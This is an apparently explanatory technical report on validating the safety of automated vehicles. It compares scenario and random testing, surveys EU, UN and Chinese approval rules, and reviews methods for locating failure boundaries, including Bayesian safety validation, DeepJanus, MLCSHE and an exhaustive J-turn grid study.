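Scenario results can produce a failure probability if testers know how much each class matters. With wᵢ for class i's share of real use and θᵢ for the system's failure rate within it, the weighted sum from Zhao and colleagues is

P(fail) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

To use this formula, testers need three kinds of information:

- They need the shares wᵢ, which usually have to come from driving data.
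- They need each θᵢ for the mix of conditions that real traffic produces within the class. Testers who run only the nastiest concrete scenarios will get a different number unless they correct it with importance weights.
- They need classes that don't overlap and that add up to all of real use, including a class for everything nobody listed.

Making sure the catalogue is complete is probably the hardest part. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), more research is needed to identify which categories of scenario a complete risk assessment requires. If the catalogue omits a class of scenario that makes up 0.1% of real use, and that class goes untested, the testers can't rule out an overall failure probability of 0.1%, even if the car never fails in any other scenario.

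Testers can at least estimate what share of encounters the catalogue leaves out. If they draw n encounters at random from driving logs and all of them fit the catalogue, then by the rule of three the unlisted share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes three million encounters. The logs can come from cars with human drivers, which is much cheaper than driving the system under test, although people may behave differently around a driverless car.

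The European rules suggest a target that testers could divide among scenarios: one death per ten million hours of operation, as an indicative figure for bringing a system to market. Suppose 100 types of scenario share that allowance equally. How safe the car must be in each one then depends on how often it comes up:

| How often the scenario occurs | Allowed chance of a death each time | Death-free runs needed |
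|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| Once in a million hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

Scenario testing is therefore most practical for rare emergencies, which seldom appear in driving records and for which a few thousand good simulated runs can meet the target. Common situations need far more runs, but a fleet encounters them constantly on the road, so driving records provide stronger evidence about them.

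### Partition testing and random testing

Software engineers had a version of this argument decades before driverless cars. In partition testing, testers divide a program's inputs into parts and test at least one input from each, much as scenario testers do with logical scenarios. Intuitively, this should find more faults than choosing inputs at random.

Partition testing divides a program's possible inputs into parts and runs tests from each part. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos questioned whether this was better than random testing. In their simulations, random testing found nearly as many faults, so it could be the better choice if random tests cost less. Hamlet and Taylor examined the question again in 1990 in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*. A year later, Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically that partition testing can be better than random testing, worse, or the same, depending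 on how the inputs that cause failures are distributed among the parts.

System A shows how this works. It fails in 0.36% of the space, and the testers have 300 runs:

| How testers spend 300 runs | Chance of finding A's fault |
|---|---|
| At random over the whole space | 66.5% |
| 30 in each of ten equal speed bands | 67.1% |
| Half in a small suspect box that contains the fault, half elsewhere | Nearly 100% |
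| Half in a suspect box of the same size that doesn't contain it, half elsewhere | 43% |

Weyuker and Jeng proved that dividing the space into equal parts and running the same number of tests in each can't do worse than random testing, but in this example the gain is less than one percentage point. Almost all the benefit comes from the engineer's knowledge of where to look, and a wrong guess does more harm here than dividing the space evenly could make up for. Companies could record how often their engineers' suspicions turn out to be right. An assessor would learn more about a catalogue's value from that record than from the catalogue's length.

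### Which method leaves the safer car?

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues recount that Edward Adams examined large IBM software systems and classed more than three in five of their faults as "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 500 of these prevents one failure every ten years, whereas fixing a single five-year bug prevents two. Random testing tends to find the five-year bug first because it causes failures more often, while a search for unusual situations may find mostly 5,000-year bugs.

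A bug that appears on average once in 5,000 years of operation can still matter in a car. If a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, 5,000 years is 250 million miles. A bug that kills someone that often adds 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than a third of the rate of 1.09 used earlier for human driving in the US. Adams's result is a good reason to weight faults by frequency and severity, but it doesn't justify ignoring rare ones.

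Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches by the failure probability that remains after testing and repair. They adapt a 1998 model by Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini, and simplify it to a car with one failure region of probability q. If any test hits the region, engineers remove it completely and introduce no new faults. After t random runs, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)^t

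In scenario-based testing, each run in class i has a chance dᵢ of hitting the region, and class i gets tᵢ runs. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

Zhao and colleagues work through two cases. In one, the fault can appear in every class, as a fault in recognising pedestrians might, and each scenario test has the same chance d of revealing it. Scenario testing does better than random testing if d is greater than q, the chance that a run of ordinary driving provokes the fault. If q is 100 per million, 10,000 random runs leave an expected 37 failures per million. The same number of scenario tests leaves 14 if d is twice q, but 61 if d is half q. A value that low could easily occur if the catalogue consists mainly of textbook situations in clear daylight.

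In the other case, the fault lies inside a single class, and testers divide their runs equally among n classes. Within that class, a scenario test is as likely to hit the fault as a random run would be. Scenario testing wins clearly if the faulty class makes up much less than 1/n of real use, and loses if it makes up much more. With 100 classes and the same q and t, the results are:

| Faulty class's share of real use | Failure rate inside it | Left after scenario tests, per million | Left after random runs, per million |
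|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003 | 37 |
| 1% | 1% | 37 | 37 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90 | 37 |

In the top row, about ten of the 10,000 random runs test the faulty class, compared with 100 scenario runs. In the bottom row, about 1,000 random runs test it, and the number of scenario runs is still 100.

These figures are averages over many imaginary test campaigns. In any one campaign, the engineers either find the fault and remove it or leave all 100 failures per million in place. The model leaves out incomplete repairs, and real testers wouldn't divide their runs so evenly. But it is a counterexample to the claim that scenarios are always more efficient than miles. It also suggests using scenarios for dangers that are rare in traffic and random runs for faults in everyday driving.

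### The case for scenarios

A serious drawback of random testing is that the tester has to wait for a dangerous situation to occur. In a prototype's first week, a scenario tester can put a dummy pedestrian in front of it on a closed track. If the car hits the dummy, engineers can replay the scenario, change the software and try again. They can then run the same test on every later release to check whether the fault has come back. Repeating a test may not give exactly the same result, but it comes much closer than waiting for similar traffic would.

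Scenarios also let engineers test for hazards they know about without needing a statistical study, such as children running out from behind parked cars. A car that can't handle this isn't ready, and a few runs may be enough to show it.

Scenarios give regulators a common standard. Two companies that publish failure rates may have driven in different cities and counted different events, but regulators can test both companies' cars on the same cut-in at the same speed. In his Yicai interview, Sifakis criticised the American reliance on figures that manufacturers choose to disclose and preferred China's move towards rules and compliance tests. Manufacturers may tune their cars to a published test, so it helps if someone else chooses the exact parameter values.

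### What the rules require

The European rules do leave that choice to the approval authority. A manufacturer that wants type-approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, declares the limits within which its system works. The authority then chooses combinations of speed, target, road curvature and other parameters. It must carry out or witness ten groups of tests, seven on a track and three on public roads, as far as they fit the system's operational design domain. The group on avoiding collisions alone lists 14 scenarios, including a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h and several obstacles in a row. Simulation can add to these tests but can't replace them.

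The chosen tests must give "sufficient test coverage", but the rules don't specify how many runs that requires. The lane-keeping test has to last at least five minutes. Demonstrating the indicative target of one death per ten million hours purely by driving would take 30 million hours without a death, so the track tests can't be the main evidence for it. The rules therefore also require the manufacturer to show that the car is safe in conditions nobody tested. The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Checking each scenario is valuable because a car could be safer than human drivers on average and still be worse around cyclists.

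*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds tests for cars that park themselves. An inspector places the smallest road user that the system can detect in up to eight positions, such as on a ramp behind a curve, and the car must stop each time. The approval authority sets the pass criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the smallest detectable road user, so somebody needs to check that it is small enough to represent a toddler. The amendment also makes it possible to sell these cars in unlimited numbers, whereas the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations of each type per year.

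The UN regulations of June 2026 depend less on fixed tests. They require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. According to a session note on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This suits a technology that varies so much between companies, but assessors must judge how much testing is enough.

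Guidance could help them, but at least one proposal would make it less specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April that manufacturers explain their choice and number of scenarios for testing the fallback response, and that references to statistical methods for setting the sample size be removed. A UN working party adopted a version of the guidance in September. By November a revised draft, which will not be binding, was awaiting final approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that also covers the UN rules.

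China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 covers cars that drive themselves with a person ready to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no such person in the conditions they are designed for (Level 4). Manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests during development, the industry ministry said in Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

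SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes three kinds of checks. Assessors review the company's ability to manage safety and audit its safety documents, and a third party then runs its own tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The scenarios reflect Chinese traffic, and the benchmark is a competent and attentive human driver. A separate draft standard, which China published for comment in September 2026, sets out tests of whether a car obeys traffic rules. A proposed revision of the road safety law would require manufacturers to pass such a test before selling an automated car.

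## How is the edge of a failure region found?

If a system passes at one setting of a scenario and fails at another, a point on the failure boundary must lie between them. Testers can find that point in very few runs. Mapping the whole boundary takes far more runs, because with several parameters it is a surface, and testers have to predict most of it from the few places where they have run the system.

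### Halving the gap

At 12.5 m/s, System A from the pedestrian example fails when the pedestrian appears 21 m ahead and passes at 30 m. To find where the outcome changes, testers can use bisection, which means running the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends still disagree. The car passes at 25.5 m, so the boundary lies between 21 and 25.5 m. It passes again at 23.25 m and at 22.125 m, then fails at 21.56 m, and the search closes in on 22 m. If the gap is L at the start, narrowing it to δ takes

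n = log₂(L/δ) runs, rounded up

For A's 9 m gap, bisection takes 10 runs to get within a centimetre and 14 to get within a millimetre. A row of tests spaced a centimetre apart would take about 900 runs. Halving the error takes one more run with bisection, whereas random simulation needs four times as many runs.

Bisection can trace A's rectangle in 40 runs, ten in each of four directions. But it has to start from a failure, and finding one at random takes 275 runs on average.

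Bisection also finds only one crossing, even where there are several. If A also failed at 26 to 28 m, the run at 25.5 m would still pass, the testers would discard everything beyond it, and the search would end at 22 m as before.

### Boundaries in a noisy simulator

Bisection assumes that repeating a test gives the same result, which may not hold in CARLA. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one test with the same traffic seed, the runs matched exactly until a collision, where the physics engine's results diverged. One misleading result can ruin a bisection, because the testers then discard the half that contains the boundary and never go back to it.

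Bulat and colleagues therefore repeat the test at every corridor width and fit a curve to the results:

P(success at width x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x\*)))

Here x\* is the width at which the system succeeds half the time, and β measures how sharply the success rate changes there. The error bar comes from resampling the runs at each width, refitting the curve many times and measuring how much x\* moves. If every width gives either all successes or all failures, the curve can't locate x\* more precisely than between the two neighbouring widths where the outcome flips, so those two widths are reported instead.

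The noise makes the boundary estimate much less precise. After 36 runs, the estimated narrowest gap between parked cars that the driving agent TFv6 could pass without contact was 2.84 m, with a 95% interval from 2.59 to 3.14 m. If the simulator had been perfectly repeatable, nine bisection runs would have located the boundary to within a centimetre.

A boundary measured along one parameter also depends on everything the testers held fixed. The agent SimLingo needed 3.38 m to pass cleanly between the parked cars, but only 2.44 m between a vending machine and some street barriers. HiP-AD needed less room between the cars (2.51 m) than at the barriers (2.85 m). An engineer who measured only one corridor would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which agent copes better with narrow gaps.

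### From points to a surface

*Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) extends this kind of search to several parameters. The search starts from one failing input and steps outwards in a chosen direction until the program stops failing. It then reverses, halves the step and continues until it is close to the boundary. Each boundary point it finds becomes a new starting point.

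With d parameters, there are 2d directions along the axes. Adding a diagonal for each combination of signs brings the total to 2d + 2^d, which is 8 directions for two parameters and 1,044 for ten. If each direction takes ten runs, a search over ten parameters needs over 10,000 runs from a single starting point.

The next step is to join the boundary points. In Huang and colleagues' example of a circular failure region, four points on the edge can form a square that fills 64% of the circle, and six can form a hexagon that fills 83%. This relies on their assumptions that there is only one failure region and that it is convex, so every input between two failing inputs also fails.

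The number of points needed to map the boundary grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so ten points along each of its dimensions means 10 points for two parameters, 100 for three and a billion for ten. A billion bisections is too many to run, so testers fit a surrogate model to the runs they have and use it to estimate the boundary between them.

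### Predicting untested conditions

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown results as random numbers that are strongly correlated when two conditions are close together and weakly correlated when they are far apart. Given the results y of the runs so far, it predicts the result in a new condition x, with a mean and a variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

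The function k sets the correlation between two conditions, k(x) lists the correlations between x and the tested conditions, and K contains those among the tested conditions.

With a single run, the formulas can be worked out by hand. Suppose the correlation between two runs' safety scores is e^(−d/5 m), where d is the difference between their pedestrian distances, and scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a run with the pedestrian at 25 m scores 1, the prediction is 0.82 ± 0.57 at 26 m and 0.14 ± 0.99 at 35 m. The second is close to the 0 ± 1 predicted with no data.

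The variance depends on where the tests were run but not on their results. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) points out that testers can therefore plan a batch of runs and carry them out in parallel. Because the variance doesn't depend on the results, the error bars are also only as reliable as the assumed correlation. A surrogate with a 5 m correlation length would smooth over the tiny failing spots of System B and assign little uncertainty to them.

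### Choosing the next run

Let θ be the score that separates passing from failing. To find the boundary, testers need to know on which side of θ each condition falls, and they can ignore the exact score of conditions that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous. Statisticians call this level-set estimation. The surrogate gives the probability of putting a condition on the wrong side:

Φ(−|μ(x) − θ| / σ(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

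Testers who always run the condition they are most likely to misclassify as a pass or a failure may keep testing one condition and neglect the rest, as *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) and Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, explain. This can happen when a condition lies almost exactly on the boundary, because the chance of misclassifying it stays near 50% however much the testers learn about it.

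The straddle rule avoids this by giving more weight to uncertainty. Testers run the condition with the highest value of

1.96 σ(x) − |μ(x) − θ|

The two rules can disagree, as these three made-up conditions show:

| Condition | Distance of prediction from θ | σ | Chance of error | Straddle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary, well explored | 0.001 | 0.05 | 49% | 0.10 |
| Near the boundary, little explored | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.68 |
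| Far from the boundary, unexplored | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | −1.04 |

The error rule selects the well-explored condition, where another run would add almost no information, while the straddle rule selects the little-explored one. According to *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019), Bryan and colleagues compared several such rules in 2006 and found that the straddle rule worked best. A later variant, in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024), replaces 1.96 with the square root of a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, drawn afresh each time. About one draw in seven exceeds 1.96 and shifts the search towards less explored conditions. The other draws keep it closer to the predicted boundary.

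Testers also have to decide when to stop. Ishibashi and colleagues let them set a tolerance band around θ, within which they don't need to know whether a score is above or below θ. For each candidate condition, the surrogate gives the probabilities that the score is above θ, below θ and outside the band. The smallest of these measures how uncertain that condition's label still is. Testers run the condition with the largest such value, and stop when the sum of these values over all candidates falls below, say, 5%. They then have at least 95% confidence that every candidate is correctly labelled as above the threshold, below it or within the band.

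This standard is demanding, since with 10,000 candidates the average must fall below five in a million. The guarantee also assumes that the real scores behave like a draw from the fitted Gaussian process, which may well not hold where a software fault makes the scores change abruptly.

### When the score jumps

All these rules need a score for how close each run came to failing. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) used a Gaussian process to look for dangerous scenarios for a driving function, first with three parameters and then with six. The method performed most robustly with continuous measures of danger.

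But a score can change smoothly in some places and jump in others. Suppose a car that detects the pedestrian at 22.5 m stops with 9 m to spare, while at 21.5 m it misses the pedestrian, brakes too late and overshoots by 1 m. A straight line between the two results crosses zero at 21.6 m. The real boundary is where detection fails, which could be anywhere between the two distances. No distance produces a margin of exactly zero. Betti and colleagues note that smooth Gaussian processes blur such jumps, so they can put the boundary in the wrong place.

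They discard the score and keep only which side of the threshold each run fell on. Their surrogate is a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a function f(x) and draws the boundary where f(x) = 0. The search then has three steps:

1. They simulate particles moving in a landscape of height f(x)², which has a valley along the estimated boundary. The particles slide along the valley floor and reach distant parts of it. This takes almost no computing time, because it uses only the classifier.
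2. From the particles' positions they choose a well-spaced set and run the real simulator there.
3. They refit the classifier and repeat.

Betti and colleagues report that the method often needs fewer runs than other classification methods, and that it helps most when the boundary is strongly curved or there are many parameters. It currently assumes that the simulator gives the same result every time a test is repeated, but CARLA does not.

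### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues also designed their method for systems that return only a pass or a failure, but they keep the Gaussian process. They score a pass as 0 and a failure as 1, and convert each score into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). Because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, they first move the scores slightly inwards, for example to 0.01 and 0.99, which gives −4.6 for a pass and +4.6 for a failure. They fit the Gaussian process to these values and convert its predictions back into a failure probability f̂(x), with an uncertainty σ̂(x).

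In each round t they choose three new runs, one for each of three purposes.

**Exploring uncertain conditions.** They run the x that maximises

σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt))

This favours conditions that are both poorly understood and common in the operational profile p. The exponent shrinks each round, so rare conditions gradually count for more. If α = 1, a condition 100 times rarer than another has 1% of the other's weight in round 1, 63% in round 10 and 95% in round 100.

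**Refining the boundary.** They run the x that maximises

[f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt))

The product f̂(1 − f̂), where f̂ is the predicted failure probability, is largest when f̂ is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when f̂ is 0.1 or 0.9.

To sample likely failures, the method sets h(x) = f̂(x) + 0.1 σ̂(x) and treats every condition where h(x) is at least 0.5 as a possible failure. It then draws one of these conditions with probability proportional to h(x)p(x). This approximates the ideal proposal distribution for importance sampling, using the surrogate in place of the unknown failure region.

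They run the system on all three conditions, refit the surrogate and start the next round. At the end they divide the space into a grid, of 500 by 500 points for two parameters, and add up the probability of the points where the surrogate predicts a failure:

P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ), where g(x) is 1 if f̂(x) ≥ ½ and 0 otherwise

This takes 250,000 predictions but no further runs of the system. In *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure*, Bect and colleagues (2010) had earlier proposed using a surrogate to estimate a failure probability when simulations are too slow for plain Monte Carlo.

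The weights in this sum account for how common each condition is, but they can't correct the surrogate's wrong predictions. Importance weights applied to real outcomes would give a correct estimate on average. Here, if a failure region lies between the tested points and the surrogate predicts passes there, that region adds nothing to the estimate.

For systems whose outcomes are partly random, Moss and colleagues weight the real outcomes instead. They tried this on a simulated agent that has to work out its position from noisy observations. The agent fails in about 0.04% of ordinary runs, but it failed in about 9% of the runs they chose.

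### The runway detector

Moss and colleagues then applied the method to the runway detector. They varied the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and generated the images in the flight simulator X-Plane. Their operational profile puts most approaches close to a 3-degree slope and gives more weight to short distances, where detecting the runway matters most.

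After 333 rounds, or 999 runs, they had found 571 failures in several separate regions. The same number of runs drawn at random from the profile would have produced about 6. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 runs to estimate a probability of that size with a relative error of 10%.

Nobody knows the true value, so the runway test can't show how accurate the estimate is. The estimate settled because new runs had stopped changing the surrogate much, but that could also happen if the surrogate had missed something. Moss and colleagues could perhaps have checked the estimate directly, since 17,000 images at one second each would take less than five hours.

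The best support for the estimate is indirect. It comes from a test function whose failure region resembles the runway detector's and for which the right answer can be calculated. With 999 runs, the new method came within 0.7% of that answer. The same surrogate fitted to 999 runs spread evenly or at random had an error of between 26% and 58%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of runs. That choice mattered less on a function with three smooth failure regions, where an ordinary grid had an error of 0.3% and the new method 0.1%.

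Xwing, the company developing the detector, was using the work in 2023 to supplement its application to certify an autonomous cargo aircraft. Moss and colleagues suggest learning the operational profile from flight data and flying a sample of the safe test conditions to check the simulator. Adding parameters such as weather, time of day and roll angle would make the test more realistic. But with five parameters, their grid of 500 points per parameter would have 31 trillion points, so they would have to sample the surrogate instead.

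### Two separate failure regions

Moss and colleagues tried the three rules separately and together to find out what each contributes. They used a test function with two square failure regions, one less likely under the profile than the other. Every combination had 90 runs, and they repeated each experiment five times.

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Relative error of P(fail) | Share of space classified correctly |
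|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 0.04 | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 0.94 | 96.0% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 0.22 | 96.0% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 0.18 | 98.0% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 0.25 | 96.5% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 0.10 | 97.6% |
| All three | 30% | 0.036 | 97.8% |

Boundary refinement alone did very badly, with an error of 94%. Moss and colleagues explain that it needs exploration to avoid concentrating on a single region. If the runs trace the edge of the less likely square and never reach the other, the estimate leaves out most of the failure probability, which would account for the error.

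The last column shows the same weakness. Boundary refinement alone classified 96% of the space correctly, but a surrogate that predicted no failures anywhere would classify about 95% correctly, because the two squares fill only about 5% of the space.

Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as all three rules together, and with five repetitions the difference between 0.04 and 0.036 could easily be chance. Adding boundary refinement to exploration made the estimate worse, presumably because it used half of the 90 runs. The full method found more failures to study, about 27 instead of 4, without making the probability estimate any less accurate. Testers who have few runs and don't know how many failure regions there are should probably use many of those runs for exploration, even if they find few failures at first.

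### Pairs on either side of the boundary

Roads and handwritten digits can't easily be described by two or three numbers. For inputs like these, some testers use evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of tests and keeps the best. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes a tool of this kind called DeepJanus, which looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't.

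For a lane-keeping car, the search works like this:

1. It starts with roads that the car can drive, copies each one and slightly bends the copy to make a pair.
2. It simulates both roads and records q, the car's smallest distance from the edge of its lane. This is negative if the car leaves the lane.
3. It multiplies the two values of q. If exactly one road makes the car leave its lane, the product is negative and the pair straddles the boundary. Otherwise, a smaller product counts as closer to the boundary.
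4. It also scores each pair by its distance from the nearest pair already in an archive, minus a multiple of the distance between its own two roads. This rewards pairs that are tight and that lie far from known parts of the boundary.
5. It archives the pairs that straddle the boundary, bends the best ones again and replaces some of the worst with fresh roads, preferably from starting points that have not yet led to the boundary.

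Riccio and Tonella tested a well-trained and a poorly trained version of both a car and a digit classifier. One version of the car had learned from 30 varied roads and the other from a single wavy one. The classifiers were 99.1% and 84.3% accurate. Riccio and Tonella then checked how many of the failing inputs were valid, meaning that the system should have handled them. They checked the roads against American design guidelines, which set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph, and asked people to read the digits.

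| System | Failing inputs checked | Valid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Car, well trained | 142 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Car, poorly trained | 229 | 56 (24%) |
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 (77%) |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 (91%) |

The well-trained car left its lane almost only on bends that American highway design guidelines don't allow. The one exception was a valid road within half a foot of the limit. This is useful evidence about road shape, but Riccio and Tonella varied nothing else, and every road was flat and in clear daylight.

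The better digit classifier classifies 99% of ordinary digits correctly, but people could read more than three-quarters of the sampled digits that it got wrong at its boundary. A system can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on others that it could reasonably be expected to handle.

The pairs also make sense to people. Two reviewers compared one failing road from each car, and in 79 of 100 comparisons both judged the poorly trained car's road easier to drive. However, the search does not use an operational profile, so the percentages in the table are not failure probabilities.

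### A boundary between probabilities

A pair of neighbouring tests, one passed and one failed, is good evidence of a boundary if the system always does the same thing on the same road. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, object that in a noisy simulator such pairs can turn up well inside a safe region. If 5% of runs in a region fail at random, two neighbouring runs have a 9.5% chance of different outcomes (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so a search for pairs would find them throughout the region.

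They therefore define the boundary by the share of nearby runs that fail, and in their experiments they set that share at 10%. Their method, MLCSHE, calculates a confidence interval for the failure rate in the neighbourhood of each test, from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. The score is the distance from 10% to the farther of the two limits:

score = max(|U − 0.1|, |L − 0.1|) / 0.9

A low score means that the failure rate is close to 10% and that there are enough runs nearby to be sure of it.

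Sharifi and colleagues also search a different space. They want to know which mistakes by an obstacle detector would be dangerous, and in which traffic, regardless of which detector the car uses. They replace the real detector's output with invented objects, such as a pedestrian who moves across the image. Seven parameters describe the scenario, including the road, weather and time of day, and eleven more describe each of up to two invented objects, for a total of 29.

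To make such a large space manageable, they evolve scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations. They run each scenario with several outputs and give it the score of its best combination. They score the outputs in the same way. They then pair the best scenario and a few random ones with the next generation of outputs, and vice versa. A scenario that leads to the boundary with one detector error can therefore help the search find other errors that lead there.

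They tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA. A run counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. Each search had about 1,300 simulations of five minutes each, and they repeated it ten times. They compared it with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves all 29 parameters together. The table gives the average number of clearly different boundary tests that each method found, at four levels of strictness:

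| Highest score allowed | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

MLCSHE finds about three times as many boundary tests as the genetic algorithm at the two looser levels. At the stricter level of 0.05, its lead is less certain (p = 0.049, while the paper's significance threshold is 0.01), and at 0.03 the genetic algorithm finds more because it concentrates its runs in fewer places. Part of MLCSHE's lead may come from tuning, since Sharifi and colleagues tuned it on two benchmark problems but used recommended settings for the genetic algorithm.

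No method reached a score of 0.01, because by the formula this would take more than 4,000 runs per neighbourhood at 95% confidence, over three times the entire budget. A score of 0.10 takes about 30 runs, and a score of 0.05 takes about 160. Even the tests that score 0.10 mark the boundary only roughly, because the interval around each can range from 1% to 19%.

An engineer would also struggle to learn much from 58 combinations of 29 numbers. Sharifi and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to explain why a detector error is dangerous in some scenarios and harmless in others. They intend the boundary mainly for a run-time monitor, which could compare the car's current situation with these combinations without anyone having to interpret them.

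## How much of a failure region do the methods miss?

Testers can tell how many failures a search missed only if they know the whole failure region, and for a real system they never do. Researchers therefore choose a test space small enough to run in full, record the outcome of every condition, and check how much of the failure region a method that runs fewer tests would have found.

### Every condition of the J-turn

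Chandra Shekar and colleagues did this for the J-turn controller. It follows a fixed schedule: accelerate in reverse, steer hard, counter-steer, accelerate forwards, brake. Its developers had tuned the schedule with language-model agents, which revised it after each simulated attempt. The later study varied two of the controller's own settings and four other parameters:

| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
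| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14 or 18 m/s |
| Heading change at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90° or 105° |
| Weather | Clear, cloudy, fog or rain |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 6.5 s |
| Time of day | Day or night |
| Time the run continues afterwards | 0, 5 or 10 s |

The controller passed in 195 of the 1,152 conditions. The team then replayed an adaptive search on the logged results, so that each time the search requested a condition it received the outcome already on file. The search has four stages:

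1. It tests the corners of the space, meaning every combination of the lowest and highest levels of the five ordered parameters, in each kind of weather. This takes 2⁵ × 4 = 128 runs.
2. Where two tested points on the same line disagree, it uses bisection to find where the outcome changes (60 runs).
3. It probes the middle levels, in case something happens there that the corners can't reveal (32 runs).
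4. It tests every untested neighbour of each pass, until tested points surround all the passes it knows of (411 runs).

The search repeats the second and fourth stages until they add nothing new. It starts at the corners because physical failures tend to occur at extremes, such as the highest speed.

After 631 runs, or 55% of the grid, the search had found 181 of the 195 passes. The same number of random runs would find about 107 on average. The search found fewer failures than random testing would, 450 instead of about 524, but a tester who assumed that every untested condition fails would be wrong about only 14 of the 1,152 conditions in the grid.

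By the team's two coverage indices, the search had tested 100% of the parameter levels and found 92.8% of the boundary. The second figure is exactly 181/195, which means that every passing case on this grid of two to four levels per parameter has a failing neighbour, so the "boundary" is the entire safe region.

The 14 missed passes all lie at a counter-steering threshold of 75°. Twelve are among the 96 conditions with a reverse speed of 14 m/s, and two are among the 96 at 18 m/s. The search tried 36 conditions in the first group and 32 in the second, and all of them failed. A random choice of 36 conditions from the first group would have had only about a 0.2% chance of missing all twelve passes. The search presumably missed them because its runs clustered around the corners and edges.

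If a search misses a small safe island, the operator loses a few usable settings. But the J-turn controller is unusual in failing most of the time. For a system that nearly always works, the islands would be failures, and a search that missed them in the same way would map them as safe.

A better choice of parameters could have saved more runs than the search did. Time of day and the time after the manoeuvre made almost no difference. The controller passed 16.8% of runs by day and 17.0% at night. The team had included both parameters as checks on the test set-up and expected no effect. Without them, the grid has 192 conditions, and running each once would take less than a third of the search's 631 runs.

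### From 90% to 17%

The controller's developers had reported a success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting state. On the grid, the controller completed the spin in 18.7% of runs and passed in 16.9%. The requirement to stop rotating and sliding therefore explains very little of the drop in success rate, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute the rest to conditions the developers never varied.

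However, six of the twelve combinations of the controller's speed and heading thresholds, half of the grid, each failed in all 96 runs. No run with a 0.5 s wait succeeded either, most likely because the simulated car was still settling on its suspension. At the best combination, 54 of 96 runs passed, or 54 of 72 (75%) excluding the 0.5 s waits. Much of the gap between 90% and 17% comes from which conditions each team chose to count.

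The grid also showed an interaction between reverse speed and counter-steer timing that testing one parameter at a time would miss. Starting to counter-steer later helps at 10 m/s but prevents the car from completing the turn at 6 m/s.

Even a complete map depends on what counts as a pass. The simulator's built-in score measured the heading at the end of the whole run, allowed an error of 25°, and rejected any run with a collision flag. This score and the team's criterion gave different results in 191 conditions. The built-in score also ranked 18 m/s with 105° as the best combination, at 54.2%, although it was one of the worst on the grid and no car completed the turn there while the controller was active. These cars had typically reached about 158° when the controller handed back control, and they coasted the rest of the way.

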